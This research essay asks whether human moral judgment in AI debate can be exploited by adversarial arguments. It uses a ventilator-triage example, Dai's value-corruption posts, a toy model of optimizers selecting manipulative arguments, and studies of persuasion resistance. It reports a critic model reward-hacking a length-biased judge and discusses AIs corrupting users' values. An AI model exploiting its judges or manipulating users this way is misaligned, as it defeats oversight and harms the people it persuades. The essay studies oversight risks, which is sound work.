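# Can human moral judgment be exploited by argument? Adversarial inputs, resistance to persuasion, and AI debate

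## Debate, its judges and adversarial examples

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge picks the winner, and developers train both systems on the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a person who could not find the right answer alone might still tell which side argued better, as a beginner can count the score at the end of a Go game between two masters.

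The debaters learn only from the judge's verdicts. For questions of fact, researchers can test those verdicts against known answers. They have no such answers for moral questions, so the method depends on how a person's moral judgment responds to arguments that a very capable system has chosen because they win.

### How a debate runs

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
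2. Each states an answer. The two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's gain is the other side's loss, and training pushes each debater to win more often.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour whichever debater said "the most useful true thing". In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This exchange follows only one line through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the rest of the tree, because a debater who saw a better line would have taken it.

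The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues tested this informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog, which two human debaters could see but the judge could not. Each debater could reveal a single pixel, and the honest player usually won. Suppose the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would leave green above or below the spot, and the dispute narrows until one pixel settles it.

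The hope for debate can also be stated mathematically, with the human judge replaced by *H*, a fast computer procedure that reads a question *q* and some statements and outputs yes or no. With one debater making one statement *x*, the answer is yes if some statement gets a yes from *H*, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). If an opponent replies with *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), so the first debater needs a statement that gets a yes whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that *H* checks the last step without mistakes, whereas human judges can make mistakes.

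Human time is also expensive, so Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. Recent experiments often use an AI judge from the start. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Google Gemini model to play both sides, solving mathematics problems under one prompt and criticizing the solutions under another. RLAIF is training on rewards from another AI model, and reward hacking is collecting the reward without doing the task. A weaker model, which stayed the same throughout training, voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

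In early runs, the critic's replies grew long and won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance. This kind of training is an optimizer, a process that searches many options for the one that scores highest. Here the score was the judge's agreement, so training led the critic to exploit the bias even though nobody had pointed it out.

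### A question without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues could detect the damage because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. They would also like debate to handle subjective value judgments, for which no such answers are available. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) notes that debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, but an experiment on debate needs a known truth to compare the verdicts with.

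When hospitals had too few ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, official bodies disagreed about whether younger patients should come first. *Systemising triage* (Meier, 2022) compared 13 national guidelines and a second one from Italy. The British Medical Association and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee accepted age as a criterion. The Swiss guideline set cut-offs that combined age with frailty. The Irish, Austrian, German, Spanish and Swedish documents rejected exclusion by age, and the two Italian bodies contradicted each other.

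Public opinion is also mixed. *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a survey of the British public, found that people who had to choose preferred the younger patient even when both patients had the same chance of survival and the same remaining life expectancy. In a German survey, *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, 26.5% of respondents would treat the younger patient first, 18.7% would treat the older one first, and 20.5% would draw lots. Most of the others did not know or refused to answer.

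Both debaters would have respectable arguments. One could argue from "fair innings", the idea that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life and that the old have already had theirs. The same debater could also ask the judge to choose without knowing which patient the judge will turn out to be. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* argues that it would then be rational to save a 20-year-old with about 60 years left rather than a 60-year-old with about 20. The opponent could answer, as the Irish guideline does, that excluding people by age implies that some groups are more worth saving than others. Members of the public who discussed the question in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* rejected the fair innings principle at the outset and continued to reject it.

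Some of this dispute is factual. Medical data can show how strongly age predicts survival, and a debate can expose false figures about it. Once the debaters agree on the figures, the judge still has to decide whether a patient's age should count.

That remainder makes it hard to say when a debater has misled the judge. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which ventilator policy they would want if they did not know whether they were younger or older. In samples of 414 and 1,276 people, the exercise moved preferences towards saving the young and reversed older participants' opposition. Huang and colleagues interpreted this as removing a self-serving bias. Someone who thinks the exercise assumes one particular theory of justice could call the same shift manipulation, and there is no agreed correct answer against which to check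 either interpretation.

Irving and colleagues raised the opposite concern, that a judge may start from a mistaken sentiment about a complex moral question and refuse to give it up. They wrote that one can therefore believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and remain sceptical about such questions.

### Adversarial examples

The worry that arguments could exploit a judge borrows its clearest model from computer vision. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gives a wrong answer it would not otherwise give. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, set out the formal version. Let *f* be a classifier and *x* an image that *f* labels correctly. The attacker chooses a wrong class *t* in advance and looks for a change δ such that

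*f*(*x* + δ) = *t*, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on it. Without a limit, the attacker could swap one picture for another. When ε is small, people still see what they saw before. Wichmann and Geirhos took a photograph of bananas and, by changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, made ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, label it a crocodile, a power drill or a baseball, whichever the attacker chose. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even this narrow problem remains largely unsolved.

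Each part of the definition has a rough counterpart when the classifier is a moral judge and the input is an argument.

| Part | Image classifier | Moral judge |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier *f* | A network that labels images | A person, or a model that predicts the person's verdicts |
| Input *x* | A photograph of bananas | A case, with the arguments heard so far |
| Change δ | Faint noise across the pixels | A further argument, or a new way of presenting the case |
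| Limit ε | 1% of the brightness range per pixel | No agreed measure |
| Target *t* | "Crocodile" | The verdict a debater is arguing for |
| Standard of error | People still see bananas | What the judge would endorse on full and calm reflection |

An adversarial input to moral judgment is an argument or presentation, found by a search, that shifts a judge's moral verdict in a way the judge would reject on full and calm reflection.

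The parallel is weakest at the limit ε. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) notes that readers can see every altered character in a text, so no change is invisible. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) list four requirements that researchers have used instead: the new text must keep the original meaning, stay grammatical, keep most of the original characters, or arouse no suspicion in a reader. When they tightened the requirements on meaning and grammar in one attack that swaps words for synonyms, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

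A debater has more freedom than that, since a new argument need not resemble anything the judge has already read. In the ventilator case, defining a "small" change as one that adds no good reason for changing the verdict would require taking a side first, because the debaters disagree about whether a patient's age is a good reason for anything.

The comparison with adversarial examples is also weak on what counts as an error. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that hard images, ambiguous images and visual illusions are not adversarial examples, because a real attack works on arbitrary images, including those that everyone finds easy. By that test, changing a judge's mind about whether age should affect who gets a ventilator proves little, since the case resembles an ambiguous picture. A closer match to the banana example would be a short argument that got an ordinary judge to approve of withholding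 ventilators from patients of one religion, since the guidelines in Meier's comparison broadly agree that religion must make no difference.

Attackers also search differently in the two settings. They can use a neural network's gradients to calculate which pixels to alter, but they can't get gradients from a human brain. They can get them from a model that predicts human verdicts. However, that model is also a neural network and has its own adversarial examples. An argument that fools the model may not persuade a person, so a weakness in the model only suggests where a human judge might be weak.

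### Judgments, attitudes and values

Studies of persuasion measure several things that everyday speech often doesn't distinguish. A moral judgment is a verdict on a particular act, policy or outcome, such as "this hospital was wrong to pass over the older patient". An attitude is a person's evaluation of a thing or policy, recorded on a survey scale, such as 70 out of 100 in favour of priority by age. A value is a general standard that a person applies to many cases, such as the belief that every life has an equal claim to rescue.

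People can make the same judgment because of different values. *Healthcare Priorities* distinguishes the principle that old patients should have the lowest priority from the principle that young patients should have the highest. Both principles favour a child over a 70-year-old, but they differ when one of the patients is middle-aged. Researchers therefore cannot tell which principle people hold from a survey that covers only the child and the 70-year-old.

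An argument can therefore change a judgment without changing the value behind it. A judge who supported the age rule out of concern for saving lives may drop it out of the same concern after learning that older patients recover as often as younger ones. Evidence that a verdict or attitude changed is not enough to show that a value did. The AI literature also uses the word "values" differently. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses "human values" to mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, which is closer to the sum of all their judgments.

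### Two measures of change

Researchers report the force of an argument mainly in two ways. The first is a percentage-point shift, which is the difference between two percentages. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate on an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic and 57.6% of the time afterwards, a rise of 16.3 percentage points, or 39% in relative terms. The second, often used in studies of attitudes, is the number of points people move on a scale from 0 to 100. This number is an average, so a shift of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5 or that one person in ten moved by 50.

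Cohen's *d* expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much people differ among themselves:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*

*M*₁ is the average in the group that heard the argument, *M*₀ is the average in the group that did not, and *s* is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical answer is from the group's average. If support for the age rule averages 55 with the argument and 50 without it, and *s* is 25, then *d* is 0.2. If *s* were 10, the same 5-point difference would give a *d* of 0.5. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

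A small *d* can still change verdicts in a debate, because the judge has to pick a winner. If the answers in the example follow a bell curve with an *s* of 25, the 5-point shift raises the share of people on the "yes" side from 50% to about 58%. The same shift would change hardly any verdicts on a question where nearly everyone starts far from the midpoint.

### Three views of the judge

Some researchers expect that moral judgment, like image classifiers, has exploitable weaknesses that a strong enough optimizer will find. Others think that deeply held values resist persuasion, even if arguments can change passing opinions. A more philosophical position holds that a person's values are the standard for judging their verdicts, so a change in those values cannot be an error.

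## The case that moral judgment can be exploited

The idea that moral judgment might fail the way image classifiers do owes much to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety and philosophy. He proposed it in December 2018 in two short posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Both are listed in the *Human-AI Safety* index on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI safety. Researchers already knew that learned systems misbehave on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be exempt, since the human mind is also partly made of learned components, which nobody designed to handle strange inputs.

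### A small region of sensible inputs

Dai thinks that human values probably give sensible answers only in a small region of possible situations, roughly those that resemble ordinary life, and that outside this region the answers become close to arbitrary. Nobody knows exactly where the region ends. His claim is stronger than what most people would grant, which is that human judgment has a few blind spots, like a program that works nearly everywhere but has rare bugs that testers can find. If he is right, a strong search for persuasive inputs does not need luck to find a failure, because almost any kind of situation far enough from ordinary life will produce one.

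One of Dai's examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures which seem to be sentient. He asks whether the player may switch it off, whether saving the game first makes a difference if the player never means to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Dai was answering a commenter who trusted gut feeling over theory, and who had imagined a case where a grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people and the gut feeling against it is right. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience, which contains nothing like the creatures in the game. Leaving the game running isn't necessarily safe either, since it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

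The example is weak evidence for adversarial inputs. Most people would be unsure what to say about the creatures, so the case is more like an ambiguous image than like the banana photograph. Another commenter similarly said that he would be indifferent between two wholly alien situations and would not rank them at random.

Dai partly agreed, but he suggested that the weakness lies in the mental picture of the world to which people apply their values. An adversary can attack that picture. He thought that many ineffective charities might work this way, with donors who have sound values but a false impression of how much good their money does. In a debate about ventilators, the corresponding attack would leave the judge's concern for saving lives alone and distort the judge's sense of who would live. An honest opponent has the best chance against such attacks because they depend on claims that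 the opponent can check.

### How a helpful AI could do it

Dai's worry applies even to an AI that is "aligned", in the sense of trying to do what its users want. According to a summary of the posts by Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, in his weekly Alignment Newsletter, such an AI could still corrupt its users' values by accident. Addictive video games and social media are mild examples. A more extreme one is a paradise of harmless recreational drugs, where probably nobody would stop to check whether this was what they had wanted. The AI might also produce "very persuasive but wrong moral arguments".

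The AI looks for options that its users rate highly. A high rating usually means that a familiar option is good, but ratings of unfamiliar options contain large errors in both directions, so an AI that picks the top-rated one will tend to pick one that users have overrated. It can do this without any representation of the users' weaknesses, just as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to write long replies because they won.

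### Why attack is easier than defence

Other people's AI systems could also change someone's values on purpose, and Dai thinks the people trying to change them would have the advantage. Suppose a group wants an AI that converts people to its view on ventilators. The group can check whether each person holds the view at the end of a conversation, so it can run a million conversations and reward the AI for whatever worked.

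An AI that protects people from manipulation would have to let through arguments that teach a person something and stop arguments that exploit a weakness, although both change the person's mind. According to the Alignment Newsletter summary, it is hard to tell manipulation from useful information. Developers would need many correctly labelled examples to train such an AI, but a labeller fooled by a manipulative argument will label it as useful.

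The crude alternative is to block every message that might change a person's values. This suits people who think their moral views are already complete, but Dai pointed out that people who expect to learn more about ethics need to hear arguments that could change their minds. The contest therefore favours the most rigid values, whether or not those values are good.

Debate rewards the opponent for persuading the judge that the other side's argument is a trick, so developers don't have to label tricks in advance. This works only if the judge stops responding to a trick once someone has pointed it out. The judge may still feel its pull, just as people who know that the two lines in an optical illusion are equally long still see one as longer, though they can choose not to act on what they see.

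Shah did not see why value corruption deserved special attention. He counted it, along with something like nuclear war, among the bad things that competing superintelligent AI systems could do to each other's users, and preferred to avoid such a competition altogether. Dai answered that AI systems might be very good at cooperating, but that the terms would reflect the balance of power, which favours whoever has the simplest values to defend. A week later Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that this seemed plausible, though he was not confident either way. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the AI safety organization FAR.AI considered the related possibility that even superintelligent systems may never become robust to adversarial attack. They thought this could lead to chaos, a stand-off like mutually assured destruction, or an agreement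 not to exploit one another.

### Can a judge notice the trick?

Shah also questioned the comparison with neural networks. People can reason explicitly as well as rely on intuition, and by reasoning they should be able to notice that something odd is going on. He expected quick intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong outside familiar environments, but he was not sure that careful reasoning would too. An image classifier gives its label in one pass, with no separate reasoning step that could catch the mistake when it labels a bowl of fruit a crocodile.

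Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he argued that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe, and that one can override the other if people are confident enough in it. He also thought explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples of its own, in the form of arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. The check might be good enough against other humans much of the time, he thought, and still fail against a stronger search for adversarial examples. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human persuaders had already beaten it.

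Those cases show that large numbers of people can come to approve of terrible things. They are weaker evidence that argument alone can cause this. Nazi propaganda worked alongside censorship and terror, and cults often isolate their members from anyone who would disagree, whereas a debate is designed so that the judge hears both sides.

Shah eventually agreed, on balance, that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples too. His one reservation was that human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, whereas a neural network fails on images almost identical to its training data.

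The reservation carries less weight for ethics than for science. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses how scientists recover from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could test their ideas, and Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works less well in fields where testing is hard, such as psychology. No experiment can show that a patient's age should count for nothing. Part of the good record of human reasoning is therefore due to experiments that corrected its mistakes, and people making moral judgments don't have such experiments to correct them.

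One more commenter offered a dilemma. If people can never identify the inputs on which their values misfire, nobody can solve the problem. If they can identify them, they are not really vulnerable. The dilemma leaves out time. A person may see through an argument after a month of thought and discussion, and a verdict given after an hour has by then already rewarded the debater who used it. (Some philosophers would reject the whole idea of a value misfiring, since the value itself sets the standard.)

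### Accepting the weakness, disputing the remedy

Paul Christiano, who with Irving and Amodei had proposed AI debate earlier that year, agreed with Dai that people behave badly on some inputs, by standards they would endorse on reflection, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he doubted how much the comparison with adversarial examples added, because the available remedies for the two problems looked so different.

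Engineers usually defend neural networks through adversarial training, in which they generate attacks, label each one correctly and train the network on them, often using millions of examples. A human judge cannot work through millions of attacks, and nobody has the correct labels for moral questions. Christiano's suggestions were mostly about the judge's surroundings. Researchers could study which pressures corrupt people's values. Developers could make AI systems better at helping people work out what they really want, before other systems become good at manipulating them. Companies could choose safer default settings for products that might manipulate their users.

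Dai answered that the comparison had changed his estimate of the problem's size. He had expected something like software bugs in rare cases, and now expected a small region of sensible behaviour surrounded by bad behaviour. He reached this much larger estimate by analogy, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the region.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed that the problems were real and neglected, but he hoped for a more direct fix, in which developers could train the people who supervise AI until they no longer had these problems. Dai had suggested that AI systems learn from idealized humans who live in a safe and familiar environment, away from manipulation. Shah often trusted real people with something at stake more than idealized people reasoning from afar.

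A different approach is to assume that the weaknesses will remain. The FAR.AI researchers distinguished making systems robust to attack from "fault tolerant" alignment, methods that work even when some of the systems involved are vulnerable. They preferred fault tolerance because it was more neglected and plausibly workable. They were writing about machine learning systems, but developers have the same choice with a human judge. They can try to make the judge harder to fool, or design the procedure so that one fooled judge does little damage.

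Dai still had this worry in November 2025, when he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of AI risks he had spent years trying to make clearer to others. The list includes both intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI.

### Selection for what the judge misses

The arguments so far depend on what human minds are like. A second line of argument assumes only that some arguments persuade people for bad reasons and that an optimizer keeps whichever arguments persuade people.

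*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes the effect as adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim on it. When a person rates an AI's outputs, training reinforces the ones that look good to the rater. An output that looks better than it is therefore has an advantage over an equally good one that doesn't.

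Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, apply the same reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. They are concerned with tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train an AI on human approval of such work, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, and the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones they miss. Reviewers would therefore see fewer errors as training went on, but could not tell from this whether the work had improved. If human moral judgment is systematically flawed, which is the point in dispute, moral questions fit this description at least as well as safety research does.

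A toy model shows how strong the effect could be. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data about people. Suppose that the persuasiveness *P* of an argument is the sum of its soundness *S* and its exploit *X*, the part that works on the judge for bad reasons:

*P* = *S* + *X*

Both are normally distributed across arguments, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of each other. The debater drafts *n* arguments and uses the most persuasive one. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment theorist, often thinks about optimization this way, with a larger *n* representing a more powerful optimizer.

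The calculation takes three steps:

1. Let *m* be the expected value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.
2. The sum of two independent bell curves with standard deviation 1 is a bell curve with standard deviation √2. The winning argument therefore has an expected persuasiveness of √2 × *m*.
3. Soundness and exploit vary equally, so on average each contributes half. The winner's expected exploit is √2 × *m* / 2, which equals *m* / √2.

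With 1,000 drafts, the winner's expected exploit is 2.3, a level that only about one argument in 90 would reach by chance. Its expected soundness is also 2.3. In this version, a stronger search therefore gives the judge arguments that are both sounder and more manipulative.

A debater that refused to manipulate would be at a disadvantage. If it chose the soundest of its 1,000 drafts, that draft's expected persuasiveness would be 3.2, against 4.6 for a rival that chose its most persuasive draft. With a million drafts each, the figures would be 4.9 and 6.9. Training that rewards only winning will push both debaters towards choosing the most persuasive draft.

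The equal split depends on soundness and exploit varying equally. If their standard deviations are *s* and *x*, exploit accounts for *x*² / (*s*² + *x*²) of the winner's persuasiveness. If soundness varies only half as much as exploit, as it might when a debater has to defend a position with few good arguments, exploit's share rises from 50% to 80%.

### Bounded or heavy-tailed exploits

The model also assumes that very strong exploits are as rare as very sound arguments. Two changes to the model show how much its results depend on this assumption.

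In the first, each argument has an exploit of either +1 or −1, with equal probability, so the standard deviation is still 1 but no exploit can exceed 1. In the second, exploits follow a Laplace distribution, which has a heavier tail than the distribution of soundness, again with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An exploit of 5 or more turns up about once in 2,400 arguments, compared with about once in 3.5 million on a bell curve. The table gives the expected soundness of the winning argument, followed by its expected exploit.

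| Arguments searched | Bell-curve exploits | Exploits with a ceiling | Heavy-tailed exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.2 and 0.9 | 1.1 and 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 and 2.3 | 3.0 and 1.0 | 1.4 and 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 and 3.4 | 4.7 and 1.0 | 1.4 and 9.0 |

If exploit has a ceiling, the debater soon runs out of better tricks, and further search finds sounder arguments. With the heavier tail, soundness stops improving at about 1.4 while exploit keeps growing. If the tail is heavier still, so that the chance of a large exploit falls only as a power of its size, the winner's expected soundness eventually drops back towards 0, the level of an argument picked at random.

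Much of the disagreement between Dai and Shah amounts to one about these columns, although neither put it that way. If people can notice through careful reasoning when their intuition is being fooled, they should be able to detect very strong tricks, and exploits have something like a ceiling. If judgment is sensible only in a small region, a longer search should keep finding worse failures, which points to a heavy tail.

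Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, expects something closer to the heavy tail. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he described losing two hours to Twitter, whose simple algorithm only rearranges existing posts. He thought he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated live for his brain. He offered this as a worry, and his examples were addiction, outrage and brands of soda. Getting someone to keep scrolling may be much easier than getting them to approve of something they think is wrong.

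Developers train debaters by gradient descent, which improves a system in many small steps. The Alignment Newsletter notes that the model's assumption, picking the best of *n* samples, seems a poor description of that process. The model also treats soundness and exploit as independent, but they may not be, since a judge who checks the argument closely may be harder to fool.

Even so, when the search covers only ten arguments, as in the first row of the table, the three columns are nearly the same. Experiments in which people write a handful of arguments and test them on other people could therefore give similar results whether or not exploits have a ceiling.

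The columns also differ in what developers would lose by limiting the search. If the tail is heavy, going back from a million arguments to ten removes most of the exploit and lowers soundness only from 1.4 to 1.1. If exploits have a ceiling, the same limit removes almost none of the exploit and lowers soundness from 4.7 to 1.2, which gives up most of the benefit of a superhuman debater.

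## The case that people resist being argued out of their values

Dai treats human judgment as a learned system that nobody designed to withstand attack. Some psychologists who study communication would answer that people have always faced speakers who want to mislead them, and that human minds have adapted. If they are right, there may be some limit to how far a debater can exploit a judge, and the judge's deepest values should be among the hardest things to change.

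### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) points out that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and do best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. This describes a debater trained on a judge's verdicts, because the training rewards it only for its effect on the judge.

If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening did them more harm than good, and they would stop listening. Since people listen to each other constantly, Sperber and colleagues conclude that they must adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. They call the mental mechanisms that do this epistemic vigilance.

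People use some of these mechanisms to check the source. A reliable speaker must be both competent and well-meaning, and children start looking for these qualities early. Two-year-olds often contradict statements they believe are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and most of them trust their own eyes over several people who all give the same wrong answer. By age four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say false things.

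Other mechanisms check the content. To understand a sentence, a listener has to recall related beliefs, and if the sentence conflicts with them, the listener examines it more closely. Suppose a listener thinks that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy mentions that Gil is 22. Medical training takes many years, so the listener has to doubt either Lucy or the belief about Gil's job. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest revision that restores consistency. A value that supports many of a person's other judgments should then be one of the last things the person gives up, because many of those judgments would have to change too.

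Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show, to the contrary, that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards, if at all. His participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. When something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. A judge who cares about the question should be more alert than Gilbert's participants.

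Vigilance has known gaps, however. People are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training and even when the liar is three years old. Listeners also check the content of a claim against only the few beliefs that come to mind while they work out what the speaker means. Sperber and colleagues describe argument as a way to get past this check, in which the speaker reminds the listener of other beliefs that support the claim. This often helps the listener. But a debater will choose the reminders that help them win, and the judge has to rely on the opponent to supply the rest.

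The evolutionary argument also concerns averages. Listening to others could still be beneficial overall even if a few arguments defeated every check, so natural selection could have left people vulnerable to those arguments. Selection would also have acted most strongly on beliefs that harm the person who holds them. Unlike falling for a fraud, accepting a bad argument about which stranger should get a ventilator usually doesn't harm the person who accepts it. The evolutionary argument therefore gives less reason to expect protection on the moral questions a debate judge would face.

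### Brainwashing and election campaigns

Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), extends the idea from conversation to mass persuasion. He thinks people have "open vigilance", which guards them against harmful beliefs but lets them change their minds when given good evidence. He writes that "influencing people isn't too easy, but too hard" (quoted in the New York Journal of Books' review). A reviewer at Traditions of Conflict agrees that people are far less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

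One of the book's cases is brainwashing. Americans became alarmed about it during the Korean War, when Chinese radio broadcast confessions to germ warfare that it attributed to captured Americans. General Mark Clark, who commanded the United Nations forces, blamed Communist methods for destroying the prisoners' minds. Yet when the war ended in 1953 and prisoners could choose whether to go home, only 21 of the roughly 4,400 surviving American prisoners refused, even though their captors had controlled their food, company and news for months or years. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former prisoners, found that the soldiers' thinking soon returned to normal once they were back in the United States.

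Refusing to go home is an extreme act, so the count would miss anyone who returned with somewhat different opinions. Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science who takes brainwashing more seriously than Mercier does, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that brainwashing, mind control and modern "hyper-persuasion" (the highly targeted techniques that today's media allow) all combine coercion with persuasion. If the prison camps changed so few allegiances using both coercion and persuasion, then argument alone, which is all a debate has, looks weak by comparison, at least when the persuaders are human.

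Election campaigns provide better data, because researchers can choose at random which voters a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new studies. The table gives the paper's averages for the earlier experiments. Each effect is the change in support for the campaign's side, in percentage points, and the last column gives its plausible range.

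| Type of contact | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, within two months of the vote | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means contact shortly before a general election won over about one voter in 800. Poor canvassing does not explain this, because the organization that worked with Kalla and Broockman raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, but had no average effect in their experiments close to the 2016 general election. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard both sides and can follow the party label, which primaries and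 ballot measures lack.

A debate about ventilators would have no party label, which makes it closer to a ballot measure, where contact did change some votes. The campaigns were also trying to change votes, mostly by telling people about the candidates' records, so someone who keeps voting for the same party after such a conversation has not shown that their values would survive a serious attack. Still, the near-zero average shows that well-funded professionals with a strong incentive to find an exploit that works on ordinary voters had not found one they could use at scale.

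Early in the 2016 campaign, the same organization ran experiments to learn which kinds of voters responded, then sent its canvassers to those voters. In one state this brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition, according to a brief by Kalla and Broockman (2017). In their main paper, Kalla and Broockman warn that their few positive results near election day could be flukes. If the gain was real, the organization needed only a very modest search to find an effect that was hidden in the average.

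### Refusing to follow a convincing argument

A vigilant listener tries to work out what is wrong with a claim, but people can also reject a claim without finding the flaw. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended doing so in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay he later reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his own theories, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, until the replies to the rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, whose theories were about as persuasive as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.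 If someone now offers him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

He defends this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds after the argument = odds before × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)

The fraction is how often true claims come with a convincing argument, divided by how often false ones do. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. If 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones come with a convincing argument, the fraction is 3. Hearing a convincing argument should then raise the judge's odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If a debater can argue equally well for anything, the fraction is 1 and the judge should stay at 20%.

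To use this defence, the judge needs only a rough idea of how often convincing arguments turn out to be wrong, and doesn't have to be skilled at argument or find the flaw. The defence still works against a stronger debater, because the better a debater is at defending false claims, the closer the fraction gets to 1 and the less the debater's arguments should count.

The policy also blocks sound arguments. Alexander admits that only people who lack this helplessness can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A law student commenting on the essay gave the moral example of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. The student had found the eugenicists' arguments very convincing. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons and, in the student's opinion, was wrong about everything else.

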